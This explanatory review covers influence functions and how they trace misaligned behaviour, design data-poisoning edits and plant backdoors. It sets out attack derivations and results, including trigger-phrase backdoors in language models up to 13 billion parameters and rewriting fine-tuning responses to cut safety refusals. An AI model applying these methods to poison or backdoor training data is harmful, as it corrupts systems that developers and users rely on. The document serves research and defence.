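A developer may want to explain a model's general tendency, such as flattery or malice, rather than the exact words of one reply. The usual influence score depends on the loss for every word in the reply, so it can be high for training examples that match incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, February 2026) replaces the loss with a measure of a concept inside the model.

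As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can find a direction v in these activations that corresponds to a concept, for example by comparing malicious replies with ordinary ones. If a(x) stands for the activations on a text x, the total vᵀa(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. The influence of a training example z on it is

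−∇(vᵀa(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This is the usual formula with the gradient of the concept in place of the gradient of the query's loss. A positive value now means that giving z more weight strengthens the concept.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned two models (7 and 8 billion parameters) on datasets that were half harmless and half bad. The bad half contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in mathematics. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers were from 0 to 100.

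Concept Influence identified harmful examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on just the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, training on the full dataset led to an evil score of about 1, while training on the selected examples led to scores roughly ten times as high.

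One reply shows why ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence differ. When asked about revenge, a fine-tuned model recommended buying a weapon and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic and calculated each group's influence on the reply. Ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence pointed to groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression, and most of that influence came from the malicious half of the data.

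The method takes as long as ordinary influence functions, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, not counting the time to fit the curvature. Kowal and colleagues also tried a shortcut they call the vector filter, which measures how strongly each training example activates the concept before any fine-tuning. It took 57 seconds but sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, which don't look malicious even though training on them made the model malicious.

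On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, however, the vector filter did best overall. Fine-tuning on all the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples that the filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all very low, so the gain in safety is small in absolute terms. The filter chose better training data here even though it measures only how closely an example resembles a concept, not the effect of training on it.

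## How the same derivative yields poisoned training examples

People who post images or web pages that others later train on control what those examples contain, but not how much weight they get in training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) treats changing the weight and rewriting the content as separate interventions on fine-tuning examples selected by influence scores. In 2017, Koh and Liang extended influence functions from changes in an example's weight to changes in its content, and used this to design poisoned training images.

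### From an example's weight to its content

Suppose an attacker replaces a training example z with an altered version z′. We can describe the swap as a transfer of weight, in which z loses an amount ε and z′ gains it. Training then minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z′, θ) − ε L(z, θ).

The derivation for a single extra weight applies to each added term, so the parameters move at the rate −H⁻¹(∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)). When ε reaches 1/n, z has no weight left and z′ has taken its place. The estimated shift is therefore

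Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹(∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)),

which is 1/n times the difference between the two examples' influences on the parameters. Koh and Liang print one version of this line with an extra minus sign in front, which would send every attack in the wrong direction. It is only a slip, because their next formulas have the correct sign. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, who apply the method to larger models, print the line correctly.

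If the input x consists of continuous values, such as pixel brightnesses, the attacker can add a small change δ to it. The difference between the two gradients is then approximately [∇x∇θL(z)]δ. The bracket is a table with one row per parameter and one column per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one pixel gets brighter. This gives

Δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇x∇θL(z)] δ,

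and, by the chain rule, the loss on a query q changes by about

−(1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇x∇θL(z)] δ.

The expression multiplying δ is a vector with one number per pixel of the training image. It is the gradient of the loss on the query image with respect to those pixels. To raise that loss, the attacker brightens the pixels with positive numbers and darkens those with negative ones.

Computing the list takes little more work than computing an ordinary influence score. A program calculates s = H⁻¹∇L(q) once, as before. The product sᵀ∇L(z) is then a single number that depends on the pixels of z, so standard software can differentiate it with respect to those pixels without building the table.

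### Moving one of three points

The formula is easy to check on the earlier line fit to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The fitted slope is 23/14 and H is 14/3, so H⁻¹/n is 1/14. The gradient of the third point's loss is (θx − y)x.

If we raise the third point's y, this gradient changes at a rate of −x = −3, so the slope should rise by 3/14, or about 0.214, per unit. If we raise its x instead, the gradient changes at a rate of 2θx − y = 54/14, so the slope should fall at a rate of 54/196, or about 0.276, per unit.

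We can also write the slope exactly as a function of the third point's coordinates:

θ = (5 + xy)/(5 + x²).

Its derivative with respect to y is x/(5 + x²) = 3/14. Its derivative with respect to x is (y(5 + x²) − 2x(5 + xy))/(5 + x²)² = (84 − 138)/196 = −54/196. Both match the formula. With the stray minus sign, the formula would imply that raising the point lowers the line.

The estimates can be wrong for larger changes. The table compares the actual change in the slope with the estimates from two formulas, one for a small δ and one for a full swap.

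| Change to the third point | Small-change formula | Swap formula | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| y from 6 to 7 | +0.214 | +0.214 | +0.214 |
| x from 3 to 3.1 | −0.028 | −0.029 | −0.028 |
| x from 3 to 4 | −0.276 | −0.393 | −0.262 |

The formula is exact for a change in y of any size because changing y, unlike deleting the point, doesn't change the curvature. Moving x to 4 raises the total curvature from 14 to 21, but the swap formula still uses 14. Multiplying its estimate by 14/21 gives exactly −0.262. Koh and Liang point out that the swap formula applies to changes of any size, including a new word or label, because weight can move smoothly between any two examples. The resulting estimate is not necessarily accurate.

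At the query x = 4, the line predicts 6.57, but the correct answer is 4. The query's loss rises by about 2.20 per unit increase in the third point's y and falls by about 2.83 per unit increase in that point's x. An attacker can therefore worsen the prediction by moving the point up and to the left. In a clean-label attack, y must stay the same, so the attacker can change only x. Lowering x from 3 to 2.9 should raise the query's loss by 0.283, and the actual increase is 0.289.

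The derivative is also useful outside attacks, because it can show which part of a training example matters. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using 127 facts about each of roughly 20,000 patients. They deliberately removed most of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The model then made many mistakes on children in the test set. For one such mistake, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, and the derivative with respect to their records pointed to the entry that marked them as children. The model's weights alone would not have revealed this, because 14 other entries had larger weights.

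### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The formula describes a single small step. To state the attacker's whole problem, let D be the training data and θ̂(D) the parameters that result from training on it. The attacker wants to

minimise A(θ̂(D)) over the permitted D, where θ̂(D) minimises R(θ; D) over θ.

The function A measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. For a targeted attack, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss on the chosen test image, computed with the attacker's preferred label. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) adds a penalty for altering the data, since a careful attacker would rather change little.

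One minimisation sits inside the other, and the data affect A only through the result of training. θ̂(D) usually has no formula, and such two-level problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently.

But a minimum has one property we can use, which is that the gradient there is zero. This must hold both before and after the attacker changes the data. If the input of one example moves by δ and the parameters respond by Δ, the two effects on the average gradient have to cancel:

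HΔ + (1/n)[∇x∇θL(z)]δ = 0.

Solving for Δ gives −(1/n)H⁻¹[∇x∇θL(z)]δ, the same formula as before. This derivation, called implicit differentiation, doesn't use the weight of an example, but it requires H to be invertible and the data to change continuously. The attacker can then treat the outer problem like ordinary training, repeatedly calculating the derivative, using it to alter the data slightly, and retraining. Like other gradient methods, this may end at a poor local solution.

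### Two earlier attacks

Researchers had used this gradient for poisoning before anyone connected it with influence functions. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, studied an attacker who adds one image to the training set, picks its label, and tries to raise the error on all test images. A trained support vector machine satisfies a set of equations involving the training points that lie exactly on its margin. The solution must change with the added image so that these equations still hold, and this gives the derivative. The calculation is valid only while no point joins or leaves the margin, so the researchers moved the image in small steps and updated the solution after each.

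Biggio and colleagues trained on 100 images of two digits, such as 7s and 1s. In the runs they illustrated, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. One image in 100 is a larger share of the data than most later attacks use. The image was also mislabeled, since it started as a real 7 with the label "1". The attack then gradually straightened the lower part of the 7 until it looked more like a 1. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows the training data, which they called "generally, an unrealistic assumption".

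Mei and Zhu worked out the gradient for a broad family of models with convex losses. They note that for logistic regression, the matrix to invert is the Hessian of the training loss. They tested this case on a spam filter trained on 4,601 emails. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit" and otherwise stay nearly the same. The optimised attack achieved this by lowering the word's frequency in spam and raising it in legitimate email. By their measure, it took about 60% as much alteration as deleting the word from every email would have required.

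In their simplest example, the best attack depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. The data give the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A fitted line falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers. If the attacker keeps the sum of the squared changes small, it is best to alter almost every year a little. By the formula for a fitted slope, the largest changes would be only about five days, at either end of the century. Keeping the sum of the absolute changes small instead favors altering a single year at the end of the record, because the values furthest from the middle affect the slope most. That year would need about 170 extra days of ice, which anyone looking at the data would notice.

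Koh and Liang say that for continuous data their attack is mathematically equivalent to these earlier ones. They added a way to use it on a large image network. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the Hessian still takes too much computation in many realistic settings, and describes an alternative in which the attacker first chooses the parameters the model should end up with, then looks for data that make the gradient zero at those parameters. This avoids differentiating through training, but the attacker has to know which parameters to aim for.

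### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang tested their attack on their dog-and-fish classifier, a pretrained Inception v3 network. They retrained only its last layer, using 1,800 images, 900 of each animal. The fixed layers turn an image into 2,048 numbers, called features, and the last layer is a logistic regression on these features.

The clean model correctly classified 591 of 600 test images. For each of the 591, the attack searched for a change to the training images that would make the retrained model misclassify it. The attack moved every pixel of a training image a small step in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's derivative, cut back any change that was too large, retrained the last layer and repeated these steps. It did not change the test image or the training labels.

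| Training images altered | Share of the training set | Test images misclassified after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 335 of 591 (57%) |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 590 of 591 |

Each test image had its own poisoned training set, so the last row does not mean that a single set of ten altered images ruined the classifier. In a separate experiment, Koh and Liang altered one training image to raise the average loss over 30 photographs of one dog, and the model then misclassified 16 of them.

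The changes to the training images were invisible. According to the paper, each altered image kept the same 8-bit representation, so no brightness value changed enough to round to a different one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Taken literally, this would mean that saving the image as such a file erases the attack, so an attacker would have to supply the data in a more precise format. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) instead describes the limit on these changes as two levels out of 255, which could survive saving.

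An altered image moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when both were measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when both were measured in features. We would expect this difference because the last layer receives only the features, so a change in the pixels can affect what that layer learns only by changing the features. The attacker computes the derivative back through the entire network to find the pixel changes that move the features most effectively. A defender who compares features may therefore detect images that look normal to a person, as Koh and Liang acknowledge.

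### Why this attack was easy

The attacker in this experiment knew all the training images, the network, the training procedure and the exact test image, and could retrain as often as necessary. Retraining was quick because it involved only one layer. That layer's loss is convex, so retraining reaches the same minimum despite random differences between runs.

The small training set mattered at least as much. Shafahi and colleagues attacked the same network on the same task with a simpler method that does not use influence. They took a picture of, for example, a dog and changed its pixels slightly until its features nearly matched those of the target fish. They then added the picture to the training set with its correct label, "dog". The last layer learned to classify these features as a dog, so it classified the fish as a dog too. The attack worked on all 1,099 targets they tried and lowered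 overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average. They attribute the perfect success rate to the layer having more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), which let it fit every image, including the poisoned one.

*MetaPoison* (2020) repeats this experiment, which it calls a "simple last-layer transfer learning task", with another attack and a smaller network. One poisoned dog image was enough for each of the first ten target fish images. Since three different attacks succeeded with one image, the 57% result is stronger evidence that this kind of classifier is vulnerable than that influence functions are accurate.

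The attack doesn't need accurate influence estimates. In a model with more weights than training images, high leverage can make the estimates much too small. But Koh and Liang used only the sign of each pixel's derivative, so estimates that were three times too small for every pixel would produce the same attack. They also retrained the model after every step, which corrected the starting point for the next step.

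The advantage of a fixed network disappears when training changes all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues tried their single-image attack, with a poisoned frog and a target aeroplane, on a small network that they retrained completely, and it failed. The clean network gave the two images nearly the same features, but retraining changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's stayed among those of other aeroplanes. With a fixed network, by contrast, the last layer's boundary between the classes had rotated by 23 degrees on average, because training could fit the poisoned image only by rotating it.

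### Which training sets are vulnerable

The formula also shows which training images are most useful to an attacker. For logistic regression, let p be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for a training image. If we leave out the penalty, which does not depend on the image, a change δ alters the image's gradient by

−y p δ + p(1 − p)(θᵀδ) x.

The first term is the direct effect of the altered pixels on their own weights. The second term appears because the change makes the image easier or harder to classify, which weakens or strengthens the effect of all its pixels on the weights. Both terms almost vanish when p is close to zero, so altering an image that the model classifies confidently has very little effect.

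Ambiguous and mislabelled images have a larger p. The training image that flipped the model's predictions on 16 photographs contained both a dog and a fish. The model gave its label a probability of 77%, the lowest in the training set, and the next lowest was 90%. So p was 0.23 for this image and at most 0.10 for any other.

Multiplying by the inverse Hessian amplifies directions in which the other training images barely vary. In the two-pixel model from earlier, most images light both pixels together. The curvature is 1.8 in the direction where both weights rise and 0.2 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. A gradient of the same size therefore moves the parameters nine times as far in the second direction. Koh and Liang observed that their attack moved training images in directions of low variance, which made the model overfit in those directions.

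Koh and Liang also expected attacks to become harder as the training set grows, though they did not test this. In a direction with average curvature μ, the response to altering one image is proportional to 1/(nμ). Doubling the training set with similar images leaves μ the same and halves the response. But if the new images don't vary in the direction the attacker uses, they contribute nothing to nμ, and the only extra resistance comes from the regularisation penalty. A model trained on a large dataset may therefore still be vulnerable where the data contains few relevant examples. They suggest that developers use the size of the derivative to measure how vulnerable a model is, which would reflect both the number of examples and their coverage.

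Targeted attacks can work even when classes are well separated, although separation helps linear models resist indiscriminate attacks. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, prove for idealised bell-shaped data that linear models can resist such attacks if the classes are far apart and vary little, and if the attacker can choose only from a small set of poisoned points. Low variation helps the defender because the attacker has to move the boundary a long way to reach many ordinary examples. A targeted attacker has to move it past only one image. The dog-and-fish classifier was over 98% accurate, so its classes were well separated, and targeted attacks still worked.

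The attack's success also depends on the target image. Xu and colleagues used a method called gradient matching to alter 1% of the training images for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from scratch. They first trained clean models from 100 random starts and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly during training. For aeroplanes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 least consistently classified images and 47% of the time on the 50 most consistently classified. An average success rate such as 57% may therefore be too low for some targets and too high for others.

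The model's final confidence was a poor substitute for this record. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 91% of the time against images with an average confidence of 0.9999, but only 47% of the time against images with an average of 0.9985. Consistency did not always predict which images were easy to attack either. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, the least consistently classified images were sometimes the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues think the models had too little data per class for their behaviour during training to be informative.

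## How well influence-guided poisoning works on larger models

Koh and Liang's attack on the dog-and-fish classifier affected only the last layer of a network. Infusion, which Rosser and colleagues published in February 2026, applies the same perturbation formula to entire networks, including small language models. It can make an image classifier mislabel a chosen photograph, but in language models it mostly shifts probabilities without changing the output. Simpler attacks, which plant examples of the behaviour the attacker wants without estimating influence, have worked on language models more than a thousand times larger.

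### Fake ratings

Recommender systems, which learn from ratings that any account holder can submit, were an early target for influence-guided poisoning. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) presented what they describe as the first poisoning attack on a common kind of recommender that learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item. The system predicts a user's rating of an item from the dot product of their two lists, then shows each user the N items with the highest predictions. The attacker submits fake ratings to push a chosen item into these recommendations, using an influence function to search for effective ratings more efficiently.

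Later work extended the idea to systems that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) reports that its attack beat the baselines, but lists faster influence estimates as a remaining problem. Rosser and colleagues consider the 2020 attack the closest earlier work to their own. The main difference is that Infusion edits existing training examples instead of adding fake ratings.

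### The attacker's aim and access

An attacker using Infusion chooses one or more queries, along with the outputs the model should give. The aim is to find edits δ to existing training examples that

maximise the average of log p(m | θ*) over the chosen pairs m of query and output,

where θ* stands for the parameters after retraining on the edited data.

A program scores every training example with EK-FAC and selects about 100. It then estimates how changing each one would affect the chosen output, and edits the example in small steps up to a fixed limit. The edited examples replace the originals, and training resumes from a late checkpoint. Unlike Koh and Liang, who retrained after every step, Rosser and colleagues calculate all the edits from one trained model, so they don't correct the estimates by retraining between steps.

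Rosser and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to a stand-in model and a representative sample of the training data, and can edit 100 to 200 documents. The attacker does not control the order of the data or any later fine-tuning, and does not need access to the victim's model. Most of their experiments are easier for the attacker than this, because the stand-in and the victim are the same model and retraining continues from the attacker's own checkpoint.

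### Photographs in ten classes

The strongest results come from CIFAR-10. Rosser and colleagues trained a small residual network on 45,000 of its images for ten passes over the data. They ran 2,000 trials, one for each combination of 200 test images and ten target classes. In each trial, they edited 100 training images, or 0.2% of the data, to make the network assign the test image to the target class. They then restored the network from the end of the ninth pass and ran only the tenth pass on the edited data.

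The attack raised the probability of the target class in all 2,000 trials, by an average of 23 percentage points. The size of the increase varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

The target class was the model's top prediction in 10% of trials before the attack and 37% after it. The attack tried all ten classes as the target for each image, so in one trial out of ten the target was already the model's prediction. In the other 1,800 trials, the attack changed the prediction to the target class 547 times, or 30%.

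Retraining for only one pass also makes the attack look stronger. The first nine passes used clean images, whereas a victim who collects poisoned data would normally train on it from the start. When Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer, up to all ten passes, the effect generally faded. We would expect this because the influence formula describes small changes around one set of trained parameters.

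### Noise and planted copies

Rosser and colleagues tested whether the influence calculation mattered by running 50 trials with each of several alternatives. Random edits of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits was important. Choosing images by influence also worked much better than choosing them at random.

The program selects the images with the most negative influence, but it is less clear why these are the right ones. Under the paper's formula, they are the examples that most help the model produce the target output, yet the paper describes them in its explanation as those that most hinder it. The comparison supports the selection rule but doesn't show which account is correct.

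They also compared Infusion with replacing training images with copies of the test image, labelled as the target class. Replacing only the most influential training image had much less effect than Infusion, which edited 100 images. When they replaced all 100 images, the copies usually raised the target's probability more than Infusion did, although Infusion matched them in some trials. Using copies is therefore simpler and usually more effective, but it leaves 100 identical mislabelled images in the data. Infusion's edits are too small to see and leave the labels unchanged.

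### A different architecture

An attacker who doesn't have the victim's model needs edits computed on one model to work on another. Rosser and colleagues tested this with the residual network and a simple convolutional network, using three test images for each of 100 pairs of true and target classes. Edits computed on one network sometimes raised the target's probability by 20 to 50 percentage points on the other. They transferred better from the simple convolutional network to the residual network than in the reverse direction.

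These figures exaggerate how well the attack transfers, because they give the largest rise among the three images for each pair of classes, not the average. The experiment, in which both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, shows that edits can transfer between architectures, but an attacker could not count on this for a particular image.

### Ciphers

The second setting was a small transformer trained to encrypt text with Caesar ciphers. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "abba" into "bccb". The attack edited 100 of the 30,000 training examples to try to make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt. The paper gives this share as 0.03%, but it is 0.33%, slightly more than in the image experiments.

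The edits altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each character inside the model, rather than the text itself. No one could put such an edit on a web page, and Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for an attacker. But editing embeddings let them test the method without the added difficulty of choosing new words.

The attack still rarely changed the output. In one example, the prompt specified a shift of 16 and the attacker wanted 9. The attack raised the log-probability of the wrong shift by 2.24 relative to the correct one, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about nine. If the wrong shift had been a million times less likely than the correct one, it would still be about 100,000 times less likely.

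Across 1,517 trials, the attack worked better with a 26-letter alphabet than with a 29-letter one. With 26 letters, it worked best when the two shifts differed by an even number. Transformers trained on this kind of arithmetic often represent numbers as waves. With 26 letters, one wave only distinguishes odd positions from even ones, so it represents two shifts that differ by an even number identically. With 29 letters, every wave distinguishes all the shifts, because 29 is prime. Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies patterns the model has already learned. The results fit this explanation, though they come from only two alphabets.

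### Cats and bees

In the third setting, which used real words, Rosser and colleagues trained a language model with 8 million parameters on 2.12 million simple children's stories. They then tried to make it predict one animal where it would normally predict another, such as "cat" in place of "bee", by editing 100 of the 64,000 stories used in the last 1,000 training steps and repeating those steps.

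The measure of success was the log-probability of the target word minus that of the original word, summed over every place where the original word occurred in a set of test stories. Across 90 animal pairs, it rose by 42 on average, with a standard deviation of 40. Because this is a sum, the change at each place could be tiny. The target animal gained more than the eight other animals on average, so the edits did more than make the model less accurate. But the target became more likely than the original word at only about 0.1% of positions.

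The edits were also conspicuous, changing about a tenth of each story. One edited story begins "Once upon a stern there one". In that story the program removed "cat" and inserted "bee" several times, although the attacker wanted the model to predict "cat". It is not obvious why inserting "bee" would help.

### Why the effect weakens

Rosser and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results on language:

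- **Curvature.** EK-FAC's estimates become less accurate in larger models, and the attack depends on them for both the choice of examples and the edits.
- **Discrete text.** A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a word must either stay the same or become another word. The formula for small changes no longer applies directly.
- **Share of the data.** The stories used in the last 1,000 steps were only 3% of the training set, and the attack edited just 0.16% of those.
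- **Confidence.** A strong preference takes a large change to overturn.

If the edits raise the target word's logit by 1 relative to all other words, a probability of 40% rises to 64%, which is enough to change the prediction, but a probability of 0.1% stays below 0.3%.

The experiments did not separate these causes, but the cipher results help narrow them down. The cipher edits were continuous and affected a larger share of the data than the image edits did, yet the model's output rarely changed, so neither discrete text nor a small share of the data can explain that result. The model's confidence probably explains it, perhaps together with errors in the curvature estimate.

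### Rewriting influential examples

Infusion uses influence to decide both which examples to change and what to change them to. *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, from September 2026, uses it only to choose the examples. The paper studies abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models, with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 examples. They used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on 300 abstentions and took 1,600 from each end of the ranking.

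They then retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses. To encourage abstention, they kept each user's question and replaced the response with one of 80 ways of declining to answer. To discourage it, they used responses that agreed to help.

Deleting examples and doubling their weight had weak effects that were sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the same examples had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer after rewriting meant to encourage abstention.

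| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

"Helpful" and "harmful" refer to the predicted effect on abstention. Rewriting examples from either end of the ranking had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, although for Gemma the advantage at the "harmful" end was small. The gains came with some loss of precision, the share of refusals that were appropriate. In Qwen3.5-2B, for example, it fell from 75% to 64% when the "harmful" examples were rewritten.

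The failure of deletion is a problem for influence functions, because the scores are supposed to predict what happens when an example's weight changes. Yet the scores did identify examples whose content mattered. One "helpful" example asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original response declined. In a "harmful" one, the original response answered a vague question about music that the user suspected the model knew nothing about. Such questions are well suited to teaching a model when to abstain. On OLMo2-1B, selecting by influence also had a larger and longer-lasting effect than selecting by TRAK, loss or the model's internal representation of unanswerable questions.

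The formula for swapping one example for another, which compares the influence of the new response with that of the old one, fits these results better than the formula for changing an example's weight. The researchers calculated both influences at the original model's final parameters and found that rewriting shifted the scores towards encouraging abstention. The scores of the originally harmful examples changed sign. This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but not its size.

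Dai and colleagues, by contrast, trained models from scratch, and removing a similar share of influential sentences damaged the models' grammar. A fine-tuned model may already have learned to abstain during pretraining, and deleting fine-tuning examples cannot undo that. This could explain the difference, but neither experiment tested it.

Influence was less useful in a second test, on the refusal of harmful requests. Rewriting 2.5% of the fine-tuning responses to encourage compliance lowered OLMo2-7B's score on one safety benchmark from 84% to 42% when the rewritten examples were "helpful" ones and to 63% when they were random. On another benchmark, the score fell from 79% to 33% and 35% respectively, so the choice of examples hardly mattered. On a third, rewriting random examples did slightly more damage than either influence-based selection. An attacker who can rewrite that many responses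 may not need influence scores to do considerable harm.

### Planting 250 documents

The rewritten responses openly demonstrate the behaviour they are meant to teach. An attacker can also plant such demonstrations without calculating any influence. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

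The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but Souly and colleagues did not observe a successful attack with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. Their share was over 20 times as large for the smallest models, but the attack was about equally effective. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

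One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because halving or doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size made little difference either. The influence formula suggests another reason, which is that extra clean data dilutes an attack only if it adds curvature in the direction that the poisoned examples push. Documents that never contain the trigger should add little there. An attack that makes a model predict "cat" for "bee" should be easier to dilute, because ordinary stories about bees all push the model the other way.

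A backdoor can still fade with further training. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The effect gradually weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

### Choosing what to plant

If planting demonstrations works, influence scores might help an attacker choose the best ones. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pick Your Poison* on three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B. They kept the model, trigger and number of planted examples fixed and varied only which examples they used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%, so testing a model with a few random sets of examples can greatly underestimate its vulnerability.

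Influence scores helped when few test runs were available. With ten fine-tuning runs per backdoor, the best influence-based method succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 24% for a typical random set. But with 1,500 runs, it reached 56%, the same as the best of 1,500 random sets. A model trained on earlier runs to predict how well an entire set would work reached 77%.

Higher influence scores sometimes accompanied weaker attacks. When Muhamed and colleagues expanded the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000 on a model with 360 million parameters, the selected examples had higher scores, but the success rate fell from 36% to 16%. This is partly because the methods score each example separately. In one test, planting four copies of the best single example never worked, planting the four best individual examples worked 49% of the time, and planting four examples chosen to work together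 worked 76% of the time.

Their results also qualify the claim that only the number of planted examples matters. When they doubled the clean data in this small-scale setting, their best attacks stopped working under one training procedure, but under another, success rates still reached 71% in some runs.

### Matching gradients and following training

Other attacks make subtle edits, as Infusion does, but without using an inverse Hessian. Gradient matching alters training images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's objective. Ordinary training on these images then moves the model towards the mistake the attacker wants. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, gradient matching often succeeded even though the victim model was trained from scratch, which is a more realistic test than Infusion's main one, where the model was retrained for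 only one pass. However, Xu and colleagues altered about five times as large a share of the images, so the results don't show which method is better.

An attacker can also differentiate through the entire training process, as MAGIC does for attribution. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used such gradients to alter training data and lower a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. The metagradient attack was indiscriminate, meaning it aimed to reduce overall accuracy, so the result does not show how well the method would work on one chosen image.

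As with MAGIC, the attacker must be able to reproduce the training run, and training must be smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training often gave infinite derivatives, so they had to modify it.

### The present threat

As of December 2026, influence-guided editing looks like a weak way to attack a large language model. The largest language model that Infusion has attacked by editing actual text has 8 million parameters, and the edits rarely changed its predictions. Rosser and colleagues see no good evidence that their current attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning. Attacks that plant documents are a more immediate concern, because they have worked on models with 13 billion parameters that trained on the poisoned data from the beginning, and the attacker didn't need the model's parameters or gradients.

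Rosser and colleagues warn that attackers might use public models to design edits that also affect private models trained on similar data. Their transfer experiments with two small image networks only slightly support this. They also hope to extend the method to the entire training process, so that the edits survive fine-tuning. That may be difficult, since Lee and colleagues found that derivatives through a long pretraining run gave useless attribution scores.

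Influence-guided edits could still matter because they can cause a behaviour without containing examples of it, so a developer who searches the data only for harmful content might miss them. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed more generally that attackers who plan for data filters can defeat several common ones. The threat is more credible for images, because the edits are invisible and have changed predictions in a network where every layer remained trainable.

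Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that their work could help attackers as well as defenders. They argue for publishing it because developers need to know when such attacks succeed and fail, and because defences should be in place before the attacks become practical. They hope it will encourage developers to track where training data comes from and monitor its influence. They also say that immediate misuse is limited because the attack requires a stand-in model and substantial computing power. Their case for publishing seems reasonable, since their results suggest that an attacker who can edit 100 training documents would usually do better to plant demonstrations, a method that was already public.

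## Finding mislabelled and poisoned data with influence scores

Developers can use influence scores to clean training data, because wrong labels and planted examples often affect a model more than ordinary examples do. The scores work best on isolated labelling mistakes. Poisoned examples are harder to find because they reinforce one another's effect on the model and may look normal.

### Wrong labels in a spam filter

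Koh and Liang tested the method on a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on the words in 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails, then simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. They ranked the emails by self-influence, an example's effect on the model's loss on that same example. Over 40 repetitions, checking emails in this order repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss. Both did better than random checking, which finds only 10% of the errors for every 10% of the emails checked.

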